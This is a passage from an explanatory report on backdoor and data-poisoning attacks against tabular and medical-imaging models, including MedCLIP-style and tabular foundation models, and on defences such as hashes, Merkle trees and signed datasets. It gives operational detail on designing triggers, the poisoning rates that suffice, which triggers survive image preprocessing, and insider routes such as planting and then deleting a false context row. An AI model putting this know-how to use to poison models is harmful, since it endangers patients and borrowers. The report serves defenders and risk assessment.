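| Adult Census Income | 32,561 | 83–99% | 98% | 88–95% | 2–19% |
| Credit-card fraud | 284,807 | 99.7–100% | 100% | 99–100% | 97–100% |
| Forest cover | 588,892 | 99.9–100% | 100% | 100% | 99.8–100% |
| HIGGS | 11,000,000 | 95–100% | 100% | 99.5–100% | 94–100% |

The range for Bank Marketing excludes one published entry, 10% for SAINT. This is probably a misprint for 100%, since SAINT reached 100% at every higher poisoning rate.

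The attacker doesn't need to know which model the victim will use. Tajalli and colleagues attacked XGBoost with a trigger designed on TabNet, and the success rate was between 94% and 100% at a 1% poisoning rate. Google AutoML, a commercial service that prepares the data and chooses a model automatically, gave no warning about the data or the backdoor. A hospital or lender using such a service should not assume that it has screened the data.

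The weaker results are all on the two small tables. An attacker who saw a tenth of Bank Marketing had only about 1,100 rows to design a trigger from, and the attack's success rate fell to 52% with TabNet. The rare combination did even worse on the census table, although it had worked almost perfectly on the large tables. A small table therefore offers some protection against an outsider who can see little of it, but much less against an employee who can see all of it.

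The same poisoning rate can mean very different numbers of poisoned rows. The census experiments used 520 poisoned training rows at the 2% rate, so 1% means about 260. On HIGGS, 1% of the full table is 110,000 rows, far more than a minor contributor could supply. The main CatBack experiments tested no rate below 1%, so they don't show whether a few hundred rows would have been enough on the large tables. This is plausible when the trigger is an impossible value, since 37 rows were enough for TabNet, but that result comes from one table and one model.

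Some of the near-perfect scores are also weak evidence of poisoning. The success rates do not subtract the CatBack trigger's effect on a clean model. In the credit-card data, 99.8% of payments are also legitimate, and the published formula does not exclude them when "legitimate" is the target class. A model unaffected by the trigger could therefore come close to the reported success rate of 99.9%. The scores with "fraud" as the target class avoid this second problem, but a thief has little use for a trigger that makes payments look fraudulent.

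### Missing measurements in intensive care

In *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models*, Joe, Park and colleagues (2022) used records from patients' first 48 hours in intensive care to predict whether they would die in hospital. The data came from MIMIC-III, a public collection of records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Each record becomes a grid of 48 hours by 17 measurements, such as blood pressure, and on average about 57% of the cells are empty.

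Standard preparation fills each empty cell with the patient's previous value, or with a default if there is none. It also creates a mask, a second grid that marks each cell as measured or filled in. The mask usually improves predictions, since the choice of tests reflects how worried the staff were. Joe and colleagues used a particular mask as the trigger, blanking or filling cells to match it and changing the label.

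A poisoning rate of 0.4% gave 98% attack success on a linear model, the simplest of the four tested. An earlier attack on the same task, described in *Machine Learning with Electronic Health Records is vulnerable to Backdoor Trigger Attacks*, altered the measured values instead and needed a poisoning rate of 3% to reach the same success rate.

They also measured how well each model separated patients who died from those who survived, using the area under the precision-recall curve. This score is high when a model catches most deaths with few false alarms. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing would score 0.115 on their test set. At a 2% poisoning rate, the trigger lowered the score by up to 0.45 compared with a clean model, and the poisoned models did worse than random guessing. On untriggered records, the score fell by only about 0.01 on average. The calibration curves of clean and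 poisoned models never differed by more than 0.04, which supports the earlier point that a calibration test is unlikely to expose a backdoor.

It may seem odd that a linear model can learn such a pattern, since it only adds up a weight for each input. The size of the mask explains it. Suppose that an honest record agrees with the trigger mask in half of the 816 cells, purely by chance, and that the model adds a tiny weight $w$ for every cell that agrees. An honest record collects

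$$408w \;\pm\; \sqrt{816\times\tfrac12\times\tfrac12}\;w\;\approx\;408w\pm14w$$

while a triggered record collects $816w$, almost 29 standard deviations more. With a three-column trigger, the same calculation gives a gap of only 1.7 standard deviations, so the model could not favour triggered rows without also misjudging many honest ones. Real gaps come in runs, because a patient who misses one blood test often misses the next, and the true margin is therefore smaller than 29. But the calculation shows why a simple model offers less protection when it has hundreds of inputs.

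The attack could make the model raise false alarms or miss deaths. At higher poisoning rates, making it miss deaths also reduced performance on clean records. Deaths made up only 13.5% of the training records, so poisoning 5% of the table relabelled more than a third of them. When the outcome of interest is rare, an attacker who wants the model to miss it can't poison many rows without reducing its accuracy on clean records.

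Joe and colleagues also tried to restrict the effect to patients weighing over 80 kg. When they poisoned only those patients' records, the trigger affected lighter patients too. They had to add the trigger to lighter patients' records as well, with the correct labels, to teach the model the difference. An attack on one group of patients therefore requires control over records from outside the group.

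The trigger is hard to present at the bedside because someone would have to match a pattern across two days of measurements, which is easier with write access to the database than by skipping a test. Joe and colleagues also acknowledge that their attack may be much less effective if the model does not receive the mask. The same idea would be easier to use on a loan form, which has far fewer boxes and lets the applicant decide which optional ones to fill in, but Joe and colleagues tested only hospital data.

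### Models that read labelled rows when they predict

The attacks described so far work through training, so poisoned rows have no effect until someone fits a model to them, which may happen once a year. Tabular foundation models remove that delay. Their developers pretrain them, mostly on large numbers of synthetic tables, to infer a prediction rule from examples. A lender then gives the model a few thousand past loans with known outcomes, called context rows, along with the new application. The model makes a prediction in one pass without changing its parameters, so anyone who can alter the context rows can change the next prediction.

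Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, planted a backdoor this way in two such models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL. Each prediction used 2,000 context rows from a dataset of normal and malicious network traffic. They altered ten of those rows, or 0.5%, by adding a trigger and labelling them "benign". Averaged over five trials, TabPFN-2.5 then classified 95.9% of triggered malicious traffic as benign, and TabICL 99.7%. With 40 or more altered rows, both averaged 100%. Accuracy on clean data stayed above 99.8% even when a fifth of the rows were poisoned.

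Their trigger was conspicuous because it set several columns to ten standard deviations above the mean, which would be impossible or at least very strange in most loan tables. The result shows that context rows can carry a backdoor, but it does not establish how many rows a less obvious trigger would need. Both datasets were also easy, with near-perfect accuracy before any attack.

In the same experiment, the attack success rate on XGBoost was zero throughout. Nassiri et al. trained it only on clean rows, as a control, so this result doesn't show that XGBoost resists backdoors. When Pleiter et al. and Tajalli et al. trained XGBoost on poisoned rows, it readily learned the backdoor.

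An attacker with less access might be able to choose which genuine rows enter the context but not alter them. Nassiri and colleagues filled up to 20% of the context with correctly labelled rows that closely resembled the opposite class, and accuracy did not fall systematically. They tried only this way of choosing rows, so other selections might do more harm.

*Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (Alparslan, 2026) studies a simpler attack on newer versions of the same two models. The attacker knows which row the model is about to classify and places an exact copy of it in the context with the wrong label. This is targeted poisoning, not a backdoor, but the attacker uses the same access.

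Across 30 public datasets with contexts of up to 2,400 rows, adding a single mislabelled copy of a test row to the context reversed 53% of TabICL's previously correct predictions and 65% of TabPFN's. Three copies reversed 94% and 97%. Correctly labelled copies reversed almost none, so the false label caused the effect. A standard measure of performance on the other test rows changed by at most 0.001 on average, so monitoring overall accuracy would not reveal the attack.

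TabPFN's final step shows how one row can have so much influence. The model gives each context row $j$ a weight $a_j$, with all the weights adding up to 1. The probability of a label is the total weight of the rows that carry it:

$$P(\text{label }c)=\sum_{j:\,y_j=c}a_j$$

In the cases where one copy reversed the prediction, the copy received 31% of the weight, which was not enough to reverse it alone. But adding the copy also raised the weight on genuine rows of the wrong class from about 11% to 45%, and together they outweighed the rows with the correct label.

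Results varied widely between datasets. The financial and medical ones among the 30 give a better idea of the range than the averages do.

| Dataset | One copy, TabICL | One copy, TabPFN | Three copies, TabICL | Three copies, TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer credit | 3% | 15% | 90% | 73% |
| Credit-card fraud | 55% | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| Company bankruptcy | 65% | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Mammography | 20% | 29% | 86% | 84% |
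| Breast tumours | 43% | 90% | 100% | 100% |

Each figure is based on 27 to 49 predictions, so small differences mean little. Predictions on consumer credit data usually withstood a single false copy, but an attacker who can insert one row can probably insert three. One false copy never reversed a prediction when the context already held an identical row with the correct label, but few loan applicants have an exact duplicate.

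Ordinary models share this weakness to varying degrees. Alparslan trained three of them on the same poisoned rows, and a single false copy of the target row reversed 98.7% of correct predictions for a random forest, 52% for CatBoost (another tree-based method) and 1.8% for logistic regression. Foundation models differ in when the attacker can act. If the context comes straight from a live database, an employee who records loan outcomes could submit an application, insert a false copy of it, collect the approval and delete the copy. If the organisation fixes its context rows in advance, the attacker has to act before then, as with a training set. A search for duplicates would find exact copies, but Alparslan did not test rows that only resemble the target.

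### Properties that raise or lower exposure

It is most useful for a builder to identify the columns that the same person can influence in both the training data and a later input. The simulated attackers could alter any column, but a loan applicant can't edit a credit bureau's record of missed payments. An applicant has little room to insert a trigger when a model relies mainly on bureau data and the lender's own payment history, and much more when it uses many optional or self-reported fields. An insider with database access can alter most columns in either case.

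Range checks on either training rows or new inputs help, because a backdoor works only if the trigger gets through both times. However, they stop only impossible values. Grouping values into bands and merging rare categories should also reduce exposure, because the model can't distinguish a trigger value from ordinary values in the same band. The attack studies did not measure how much this helps.

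Model type affects exposure, but less than a builder might expect. Neural networks and boosted trees both learned backdoors easily. A traditional credit scorecard, which adds up points for each column, should be harder to attack with a rare combination of values. It can't add points for tenants who borrow for home improvement without adding them for all tenants or for everyone who borrows for that purpose, and the unpoisoned rows counteract both changes. That advantage disappears if the builder adds a column for the combination, and it shrinks when there are hundreds of inputs, as in the linear mortality model. Logistic regression resisted Alparslan's false copies best, but it was also the least accurate of his models on clean data.

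Whether the model needs information about missing values deserves a separate decision. Dropping the mask that marks missing values removes the trigger that Joe and colleagues used, but it may reduce accuracy, because the absence of a test can be informative. A builder can measure the loss by training the model with and without the mask. Even without a mask, filling empty cells with a default value can reveal which ones were empty if that exact value appears often.

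Shifts in the data may weaken a backdoor, but not reliably. Tajalli and colleagues shifted a quarter of the columns in the test data and in a quarter of the training rows, then retrained from scratch. Attack success fell to 19% on the census table and 24% on forest cover with TabNet, but stayed at 99% and 92% with SAINT. A lender that retrains regularly can't rely on such shifts to weaken a backdoor, especially since each retraining gives an attacker another chance to add rows.

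### From benchmark tables to banks and hospitals

Much of the strongest evidence comes from datasets about forests and particle physics. The financial datasets are public and already cleaned, and the intensive-care records come from a single American hospital. Researchers chose these datasets so that others could repeat the experiments, not because they represent the data that lenders and hospitals buy or share.

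The experiments also give the attacker advantages that are rare in practice. In the dirty-label attacks, the researchers wrote whatever label they wanted, whereas a lender's repayment system generates labels from actual payments. They usually took training and test rows from the same table, but a lender trains on old loans and applies the model to new ones after prices, products and application forms have changed. These studies also count an attack as successful if it changes the prediction. To get the money, a borrower may still have to pass an identity check, an income check and fixed lending rules, and a clinician who sees a reassuring mortality score can still examine the patient.

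Other differences help the attacker. Pleiter and colleagues and Tajalli and colleagues each used the same method to fit triggers to every table they tested. An insider who had worked with a lender's columns for months might also know which odd values its staff never question. Organisations also build models that researchers have never tested, with derived columns and hand-written rules that might make a trigger easier or harder to learn. A builder can better judge their own model's exposure by planting a known trigger in a copy of their table. The test should change only the columns and labels that people on the data map can change, and include a clean model for comparison.

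## Judging how exposed an imaging model is

In published experiments on X-rays and skin photographs, a patch a few pixels wide made models assign almost every image carrying it to the target class. But the researchers usually poisoned between 5% and 40% of the training images, and they added the trigger by computer to small image files. A hospital's exposure therefore depends on how many images an outsider could add to the training data, and on whether a trigger would survive the steps between the scanner and the model.

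### Three kinds of image trigger

A patch is a small block of pixels with fixed values, such as a black square. A model learns it easily because few clean images contain the same block in the same place. People can see a patch if they look for it, but a black square near the dark border of an X-ray is easy to overlook.

A frequency trigger spreads a faint change over the whole image. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad ones that produce gradual shading to fine ones that produce edges and texture. The Fourier transform gives the strength of each wave, its amplitude $A$, and the position of its peaks, its phase $\varphi$:

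$$\sum_{h,w}x(h,w)\,e^{-2\pi i\left(\frac{uh}{H}+\frac{vw}{W}\right)}=A(u,v)\,e^{i\varphi(u,v)}$$

Here $x(h,w)$ is the brightness of the pixel in row $h$ and column $w$ of an image with $H$ rows and $W$ columns, and $u$ and $v$ count the wave's cycles down and across. The phase largely determines where outlines appear. A frequency trigger that changes only the amplitudes of broad waves therefore leaves ribs and organs in place and slightly alters the shading. No single pixel looks wrong, but a model that combines thousands of pixels can detect the change, just as the linear mortality model detected a pattern spread over 816 cells.

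The trigger can also be an object that already appears in scans, such as a pacemaker, a heart-monitor lead or the letter that a radiographer places beside the patient to mark left or right. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) searched popular collections of everyday photographs for objects that could serve as triggers. They propose that an attacker can turn an ordinary collection into training data for a backdoor by relabelling the right images, without changing any pixels. The labelling contractor on the hospital's data map, who could change labels but not images, would have enough access to use this kind of trigger.

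### What happens to a trigger between scanner and model

A digital X-ray may be 3,000 pixels wide and have 4,096 grey levels. Export software removes the patient's identifying details, often blanks out text in the corners, and may compress the file. Windowing then selects a range of raw values and stretches it over 256 grey levels. Resizing shrinks the image, often to 224 pixels across. During training, augmentation randomly flips, rotates, crops or brightens images so that the model learns to ignore such differences.

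| Step | Patch | Faint change across the image | Object in the scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export | Lost if it lies in a blanked corner | Weakened by heavy compression | Usually kept |
| Windowing | Lost if the patch and its surroundings both fall outside the range | Weakened or strengthened, depending on the range | Usually kept |
| Resizing | Mostly lost if only a few pixels wide | Broad shading kept, fine noise lost | Kept if large enough |
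| Augmentation | Sometimes cropped out, otherwise learned in several positions | Partly masked by random changes in brightness | As for a patch |

Resizing is the main obstacle for a small patch. Shrinking a 3,000-pixel image to 224 pixels makes a three-pixel patch only 0.22 pixels wide. If the software averages neighbouring pixels and the patch falls inside one of the new pixels, it accounts for $0.22^2$, or about 5%, of that pixel's average. A black patch on a mid-grey background would darken the pixel by about six levels out of 256. To be three pixels wide after resizing, the patch would have to start about 40 pixels wide, or roughly 6 mm on a 43 cm detector.

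Small differences in a trigger's final size can matter a great deal. *StealthMark* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) plants harmless triggers in medical models so that owners can prove a copied model is theirs. On colonoscopy images 256 pixels wide, a four-pixel patch worked 99% of the time and a two-pixel patch only 54%.

Windowing converts a raw value $r$ to a grey level $g$, given the lower end $\ell$ and the width $s$ of the chosen range:

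$$g=255\times\min\left(1,\max\left(0,\frac{r-\ell}{s}\right)\right)$$

All values below $\ell$ become the same black, so a mark in the air beside the patient disappears if it falls below $\ell$. Faint shading can survive rounding. When 4,096 levels become 256, each grey level covers 16 raw ones. Raising every pixel by four raw levels leaves most of them at the same grey level but pushes about a quarter into the next one, so the shift remains in the average over thousands of pixels.

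Researchers have tested directly whether triggers still work after images are blurred, compressed or distorted. Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *BAPLe++*, attacked four medical models with a trigger that combined faint noise and a patch. Across twelve pairs of model and dataset, the attack success rate was 82% to 100%. It fell to between 52% and 91% when they blurred the images, and to between 45% and 88% when they applied strong JPEG compression. Compression also reduced clean accuracy, in one case from 89% to 78%. Jin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attack on Unpaired Medical Image-Text Foundation Models*, distorted and shifted chest X-rays carrying a patch, and the attack success rate fell only from 99.8% to 98.1%.

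In both studies, the researchers processed the images only at prediction time, after the model had learned the intact trigger. A hospital normally exports and resizes its training images the same way as its live ones, so the model learns whatever remains of the trigger. Processing reliably protects the model only if it removes the trigger or makes it look different each time.

An attacker who edits the finished training files can avoid the early processing steps. But when the model is later used on a new scan, the trigger in that scan must survive every step, unless the attacker can also edit the scan's finished file. A model builder can test whether a trigger would survive by adding a mark to a few raw scans and running them through the hospital's own software.

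### Chest X-rays with a few black pixels

*Explainability Matters* (Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues, 2021) used a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. Each image has labels for 14 diseases, and a patient can have several at once. The researchers put a block of black pixels into 40% of the training images and relabelled those images as having the target disease and none of the other 13. A successful trigger therefore adds a false finding and hides the real ones.

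They measured performance with the AUROC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. With a 3 by 3 pixel patch in the centre of the image, the AUROC on triggered images was 1.00 when the attacker's labels counted as correct. When the true diagnoses counted as correct, it was between 0.54 and 0.70, depending on the stage of training. On clean images it reached 0.85, the same as without an attack.

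When the patch's position varied from image to image, the model still gave the target disease a probability of at least 60% in 96% to 99% of triggered images. Shifting or flipping images during training is therefore unlikely to prevent this kind of backdoor.

Two details make the results less dramatic. First, the model in the clean control already gave the target disease a probability of 60% or more in up to 57% of images, with large differences between runs. At a stricter threshold of 90%, the figure was 27% in the control and 99.8% with the patch, so the backdoor was real. Second, the 100% success rate claimed for a single pixel comes from the stage of training most favourable to the attack. At the least favourable stage, the model diagnosed images with the pixel as well as it diagnosed clean ones.

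The poisoning rate matters more to a hospital. Forty per cent of the full collection is about 45,000 images, far more than a minor partner could supply. Nwadike and colleagues showed that a standard X-ray model can learn a tiny patch, but did not show how few poisoned images that takes. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026), about 47 were enough, but the X-rays were only 28 pixels wide, so a three-pixel patch would be almost 5 cm wide on a full-size film.

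### Skin lesions, kidney tumours and endoscopy

*FIBA* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) tested a frequency trigger on three tasks and compared it with a white patch of 6 by 6 pixels.

| Task | Data | Images poisoned | Change the attacker wants | Success, white patch | Success, frequency trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying skin lesions | 25,331 photographs | 10% | Any lesion becomes actinic keratosis, a form of sun damage | 99.9% | 99.5% |
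| Outlining kidney tumours | CT scans of 210 patients | 30% | Tumour becomes healthy kidney | 59.0% | 71.4% |
| Finding flaws in endoscopy video | 2,147 frames | 20% | Image flaws become surgical instruments | 10.5% | 16.6% |

The skin classifier was easy to attack. Clean accuracy fell only from 86.2% to 85.4%, and the choice of target class made almost no difference. The attack succeeded 99.4% of the time when the target was benign keratosis, which would let a melanoma pass as harmless.

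Segmentation, such as outlining a tumour, is harder to attack because the model assigns a class to every pixel. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) explains that the attacker has to alter regions of the label map instead of a single label per image. To repeat the kidney experiment, an attacker would have to redraw tumour outlines in 30% of the scans.

The 71.4% also includes ordinary mistakes, and Feng and colleagues give no figure for a clean model to compare it with. Another trigger they tried, which slightly warps the image, scored 22% even though it barely changed the tumour outlines, so perhaps a fifth of tumour pixels would have been wrong anyway. The frequency trigger still had a large effect, reducing the overlap between predicted and true tumour from 54.5% on clean scans to 21.0% on triggered ones. Stronger versions raised the success rate to 78% but left visible shadows in the CT images.

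The attack's low success rate on endoscopy images is weak evidence that endoscopy models are safe. The clean model was poor at detecting image flaws, scoring about 19 out of 100 on a standard measure of detection, so there was little correct behaviour for a trigger to change.

Feng and colleagues also had more control than a data supplier would. Their trigger takes its shading from an unrelated photograph, and at first the shading of other photographs set off the backdoor 83% of the time. They reduced this to 7% by training on decoy images with other shading and correct labels, and by fixing the share of decoys in every training batch. A supplier could add decoys to the dataset, but it couldn't control their share of each batch and would have to place about twice as many altered images.

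### Models that match scans with text

Some newer imaging models learn from radiology reports as well as scans. MedCLIP, for example, converts chest X-rays and report text into lists of numbers, and learns to make the lists similar when the X-ray and the text relate to the same disease. To classify a new scan, it compares the scan with a description of each diagnosis and picks the closest match. Because hospitals often lack matched scans and reports, MedCLIP pairs a scan with any text that has the same label, so one false label can connect a scan to many wrong texts.

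Jin and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of MedCLIP on data that included mislabelled X-rays containing a trigger. On a COVID-19 dataset, a patch covering 2% of the image succeeded 98% of the time and a frequency trigger 91% to 100%. On a pneumonia dataset, the frequency trigger again exceeded 91%, but the patch succeeded only 34% to 51% of the time, which is no better than chance because the test had equal numbers of images in its two classes. The patch results can't be compared fairly across the two datasets because Jin and colleagues poisoned 20% of the COVID-19 images and only 5% to 10% of the pneumonia images.

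The paper's abstract gives a poisoning rate of 0.05%, but the appendix lists settings from 0.05 to 0.2, which the published algorithm treats as proportions, meaning 5% to 20%. A hospital that relied on the abstract would overestimate the danger from small contributors by a factor of at least 100. The algorithm also reselects the images to poison in every batch, so the experiment does not correspond to any fixed number of poisoned records.

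In BAPLe++, the attacker tampers with a much smaller component, the prompt. Prompt learning adapts a large model by changing only the prompt, a short sequence of numbers that replaces words in the description of each diagnosis. Khan and colleagues trained prompts on 32 images per class for three chest X-ray datasets and three tissue-sample datasets, with a 5% poisoning rate. They optimised the prompt and the faint noise in the trigger together. The attack success rate exceeded 95% in ten of the twelve model-dataset pairs.

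A hospital could receive such a prompt from a contractor or download it from a public repository. Checking the hospital's own dataset would not reveal the attack, because the contractor can poison the clean images after receiving them. Changing to another model may not help. When a prompt and trigger made for MedCLIP were used on BioMedCLIP, a model trained on a broader range of medical images, their success rate fell by less than ten percentage points, although attacks made for BioMedCLIP weakened considerably on MedCLIP.

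An ordinary fixed patch is closer to what a data contributor could do. Its success rate was 94% to 100% on BioMedCLIP, but 28% to 51% on MedCLIP and 15% to 76% on the two pathology models. Exposure can therefore depend heavily on which pretrained model a hospital chooses.

The optimised noise may also work partly without a backdoor. When Khan and colleagues replaced the tampered prompt with a new one trained on clean images, the trigger still moved 54% of COVID-19 test images to the target class on BioMedCLIP, compared with 5% on MedCLIP. Some of those images would be misclassified without the trigger, but the difference suggests the noise is partly an evasion attack.

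### Planted triggers and accidental shortcuts

An imaging model can learn an accidental shortcut from a mark that has no medical meaning. For example, a hospital might use a portable X-ray machine for patients too ill to leave their beds, and the machine might print a small letter on every image. Because many of these patients have pneumonia, a model can reduce its loss by treating the letter as a sign of pneumonia.

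The model learns a planted trigger in the same way. Suppose the mark appears in $a$ training images labelled "pneumonia" and $b$ labelled "no pneumonia", and consider a model that gives all of them the same probability $p$ of pneumonia. A standard loss for these images is

$$-a\log p-b\log(1-p)$$

which is lowest when $p=a/(a+b)$. If 300 of the 400 marked images have the label "pneumonia", the model learns a probability of 75% from the mark. Only the two counts matter, so the result is the same whether the machine printed the letter or an attacker added it.

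For the same reason, an investigator cannot determine intent from the image alone. Two datasets could match in every pixel and label even if the portable machine produced the pattern in one and an attacker added it to the other. The investigator needs outside information, such as which machine took the image, who exported it and what the verified diagnosis was.

Wrong labels on marked images suggest poisoning but do not prove it. Dirty-label poisoning leaves false labels that a second reading can find, whereas the labels in the portable-machine example are correct. But false labels can also collect around a mark by accident. If software misreads one partner hospital's report template, that hospital's scans will have both its marker and the wrong diagnosis. Clean-label poisoning leaves no false labels, so a second reading will not reveal it.

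Natural features can also activate a backdoor. Yu and colleagues tested a black edge as the trigger on colonoscopy images, which often have black edges anyway. Depending on the model, 43% to 56% of clean images activated the backdoor. A conventional backdoor with this trigger reduced one model's overlap score on colonoscopy images from 71 to 29, which any accuracy test would reveal. On heart ultrasound, the same trigger reduced the score only from 92 to 90. To stay hidden, an attacker therefore has to avoid triggers that are common in the hospital's own scans.

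Accidental shortcuts are more common in some collections than in others. *MedQA-MM* (2026), a study of shortcuts in medical image questions, examined 1,347 cases in which a visible implant, tube or other device might reveal the answer. Reviewers confirmed nine shortcuts and judged 48 borderline. The study recommends excluding such images instead of erasing the device, because erasing it can alter the medical content or leave new artefacts.

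A wrong diagnosis harms the patient equally whether an attack or an accident caused it, and the first test is the same for both. The builder adds the suspected mark to scans with verified diagnoses and measures how often the prediction changes. Even an accidental shortcut is a security risk, because anyone who discovers it can exploit it without poisoning any data.

### What an attacker would need in a real clinic

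The attack studies use images between 224 and 512 pixels across, where they state a size. They do not show how the same triggers would behave in a model that processes X-rays at full resolution. Such a model would preserve smaller marks, but a tiny patch would also make up less of its input. Pathology slides are larger still, and models usually process them as thousands of separate tiles. Khan and colleagues classified small tissue images, so their results do not show whether a trigger in a few tiles could change the diagnosis for a whole slide.

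People who could add images to the training data often couldn't complete the attack because they don't control the labels. A radiographer, for example, can add a mark to a scan but doesn't write the diagnosis. A labelling contractor controls the labels but has to use marks that are already in the scans. Common ones such as pacemakers make poor triggers for the same reason as membership in a demographic group, so the contractor needs a rare object, and someone has to make sure it appears in a later scan.

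The easiest way to get a trigger into an image is with a physical object. A radiographer could tape a small metal marker beside the patient, or a patient could wear one under a gown. A frequency trigger or a patch of exact pixel values requires someone to edit the file between the scanner and the model, and a person with that access would have little need for a backdoor.

Insurance is a more plausible setting for a digital trigger. Nwadike and colleagues point out that fraud may account for 3% to 15% of the $3.3 trillion spent on health care each year in the United States, and that some practitioners are paid according to the diagnoses they make. An insurer might use a model to check whether a scan supports the treatment that a clinic has billed for. If the clinic's past claims and diagnoses become training data, and the clinic can edit each new file before sending it, then it controls both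 paths on the data map without breaking into any system. The insurer should count how many training images each clinic has supplied and have a radiologist check a sample of the diagnoses.

A radiologist could catch many of these errors, because a trigger changes the model's answer but, unlike the CT tampering described earlier, leaves the disease visible. A radiologist who reads every scan before seeing the model's result has the usual chance of finding the pneumonia. This protection is weaker if the result comes first and influences the reading, and it disappears if the hospital lets the model clear scans as normal without a human reader. False alarms are more likely to be caught than missed disease, since an alarm normally prompts someone to look.

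None of the four main attack studies measured how often radiologists would notice the trigger or the wrong result. Nwadike and colleagues suggest that heat maps, which highlight the regions behind a prediction, could make a radiologist suspicious, but they give only example images and did not test the idea with radiologists. A hospital that relies on its radiologists as a safeguard could measure how often they notice errors by adding scans with deliberately wrong model results to a supervised reading session.

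## Checking a dataset's origin and integrity before accepting it

After working out who could alter the data and how exposed the model is, a builder has to decide whether to accept a particular dataset. Cryptography makes it easy to check whether a file has changed since someone signed it. Checking whether the records were genuine to begin with takes contracts, phone calls and comparing records by hand, and is sometimes impossible.

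### The order of the checks

1. Identify the original collector, meaning the hospital, bank or clinic that recorded the data. This is often not the seller. The builder asks for the dates and places of collection and confirms them with the collector, using contact details that did not come from the seller.
2. Obtain the history of changes. It should list every export, merger, filter, relabelling and removal of personal details, with a date and the name of whoever did it.
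3. Verify that the files received are the ones the collector or the last editor released.
4. Compare a random sample with source records, such as the lender's payment ledger or the original scan and radiology report.
5. Accept the dataset, refuse it, or keep it in quarantine while someone resolves a specific question.

The builder should identify the collector and later editors before checking signatures, because until then the builder can't tell whose signatures to look for. The supplier should also commit to a fixed version of the dataset before the builder draws a sample of rows to check. Otherwise, a dishonest supplier could wait to see which rows the builder picks and correct only those.

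### Hashes and Merkle trees

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short value called a hash. The commonly used SHA-256 function produces a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character in the file gives a completely different hash. A hospital that knows the correct hash can therefore check a huge image collection by computing its hash and comparing the 64 characters.

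A single hash for a whole table shows that something has changed but not where. A Merkle tree solves this by hashing each row, then hashing the results in pairs until one value, the root, remains. Real hashes are too long to calculate by hand, so the example below uses a toy formula that keeps only the last two digits of a sum. With $D=1$ for a default and $D=0$ for a repaid loan, each row's value is

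$$\ell=(7\times\text{row number}+3\times\text{income in hundreds}+11\times D)\bmod 100$$

and two neighbouring values $a$ and $b$ combine into $(3a+7b)\bmod 100$. After the supplier publishes the root, someone changes row 3 from "defaulted" to "repaid".

| Part of the tree | Contents | Original value | Value after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | $3,200, repaid | 03 | 03 |
| Row 2 | $4,100, defaulted | 48 | 48 |
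| Row 3 | $2,700, defaulted | 13 | **02** |
| Row 4 | $5,000, repaid | 78 | 78 |
| Rows 1 and 2 | | 45 | 45 |
| Rows 3 and 4 | | 85 | **52** |
| Root | | 30 | **99** |

The lender recalculates the root, gets 99 instead of 30, and knows that the table has changed. If the supplier also provides the intermediate values, the lender can trace the mismatch from the root to rows 3 and 4, and then to row 3. A table of a million rows needs only 20 levels.

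An attacker can easily defeat the toy formula by also raising the income in row 3 to $6,400, which brings back the original value of 13 and keeps the root at 30. A real hash function must make such matches practically impossible to find. Researchers have found them for two older functions, MD5 and SHA-1, so a builder should not rely on either.

Every row's hash should cover its label as well as its contents. Image labels often sit in a separate spreadsheet, which a hash of the image files would miss. Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, a study of recordings of traffic, calculates the hash for recording $i$ as

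$$\ell_i=\text{SHA-256}\big(\text{id}_i\,\|\,y_i\,\|\,h_i^{\text{wav}}\,\|\,h_i^{\text{feat}}\big)$$

Here $\|$ joins the items, $y_i$ is the label, and the two $h$ terms are hashes of the sound file and of the processed version that the model takes as input. A hospital could do the same with a scan, its resized copy and its diagnosis.

### What a signature proves

A hash is useful only if the attacker can't replace it. Someone who can change a file on a supplier's website can probably also change the hash printed beside it. A digital signature prevents this. The supplier calculates the root hash and signs it with a private key, which it keeps secret. The buyer recalculates the root hash from the files received and checks the signature against it using the supplier's public key, which anyone may have. The buyer also needs to confirm that the public key belongs to the supplier, usually through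 a certificate from an organisation that both trust.

Signatures can also cover later changes to the dataset. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends signing the original data and having each person sign the changes they make. The signed versions go into a ledger that allows only additions, although the guidance accepts that organisations may have to delete old material. If someone saves a cropped or resized image, it becomes a new entry. The organisation checks the database's certificate before each training run, and if the check fails, it stops the run and audits the database.

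An employee with a valid key can still change 300 labels, but the ledger links the changes to that key and a date. This should discourage insiders from tampering, provided colleagues don't share keys and the person who runs the ledger can't rewrite it. Dahme suggests publishing the root in a public log so nobody can replace it unnoticed.

A valid signature proves that the files match the ones signed with a particular key, but the data may have been poisoned before the supplier signed it. In Dahme's experiment, changing 48 labels from "truck" to "car" made the model mistake 95.7% of trucks for cars, while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Adding a trigger to the same recordings made no difference, so this was mislabelling, not a working backdoor. A signed root would expose labels changed after signing, but it wouldn't expose changes made earlier by a compromised labelling contractor, one of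 the possible attackers Dahme lists. Dahme's conclusion that cryptographic checks are the only reliable defence is therefore too strong.

### Signatures on medical images

DICOM, the standard format for medical images, stores a scan with a header that describes the patient, the machine and the examination. The file can also hold digital signatures. DICOM's *Supplement 41*, which introduced them in 2001, called them a first step toward checking an image's integrity throughout its life.

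A scanner can sign images as it creates them. This would expose tampering like the attack described earlier, in which researchers altered CT scans on their way to the archive, if the archive checked the signatures. The archive would also have to reject unsigned images, because an attacker can remove a signature. According to DICOM (2024), service or installation engineers typically set up the scanner's private key, so the data map should include them.

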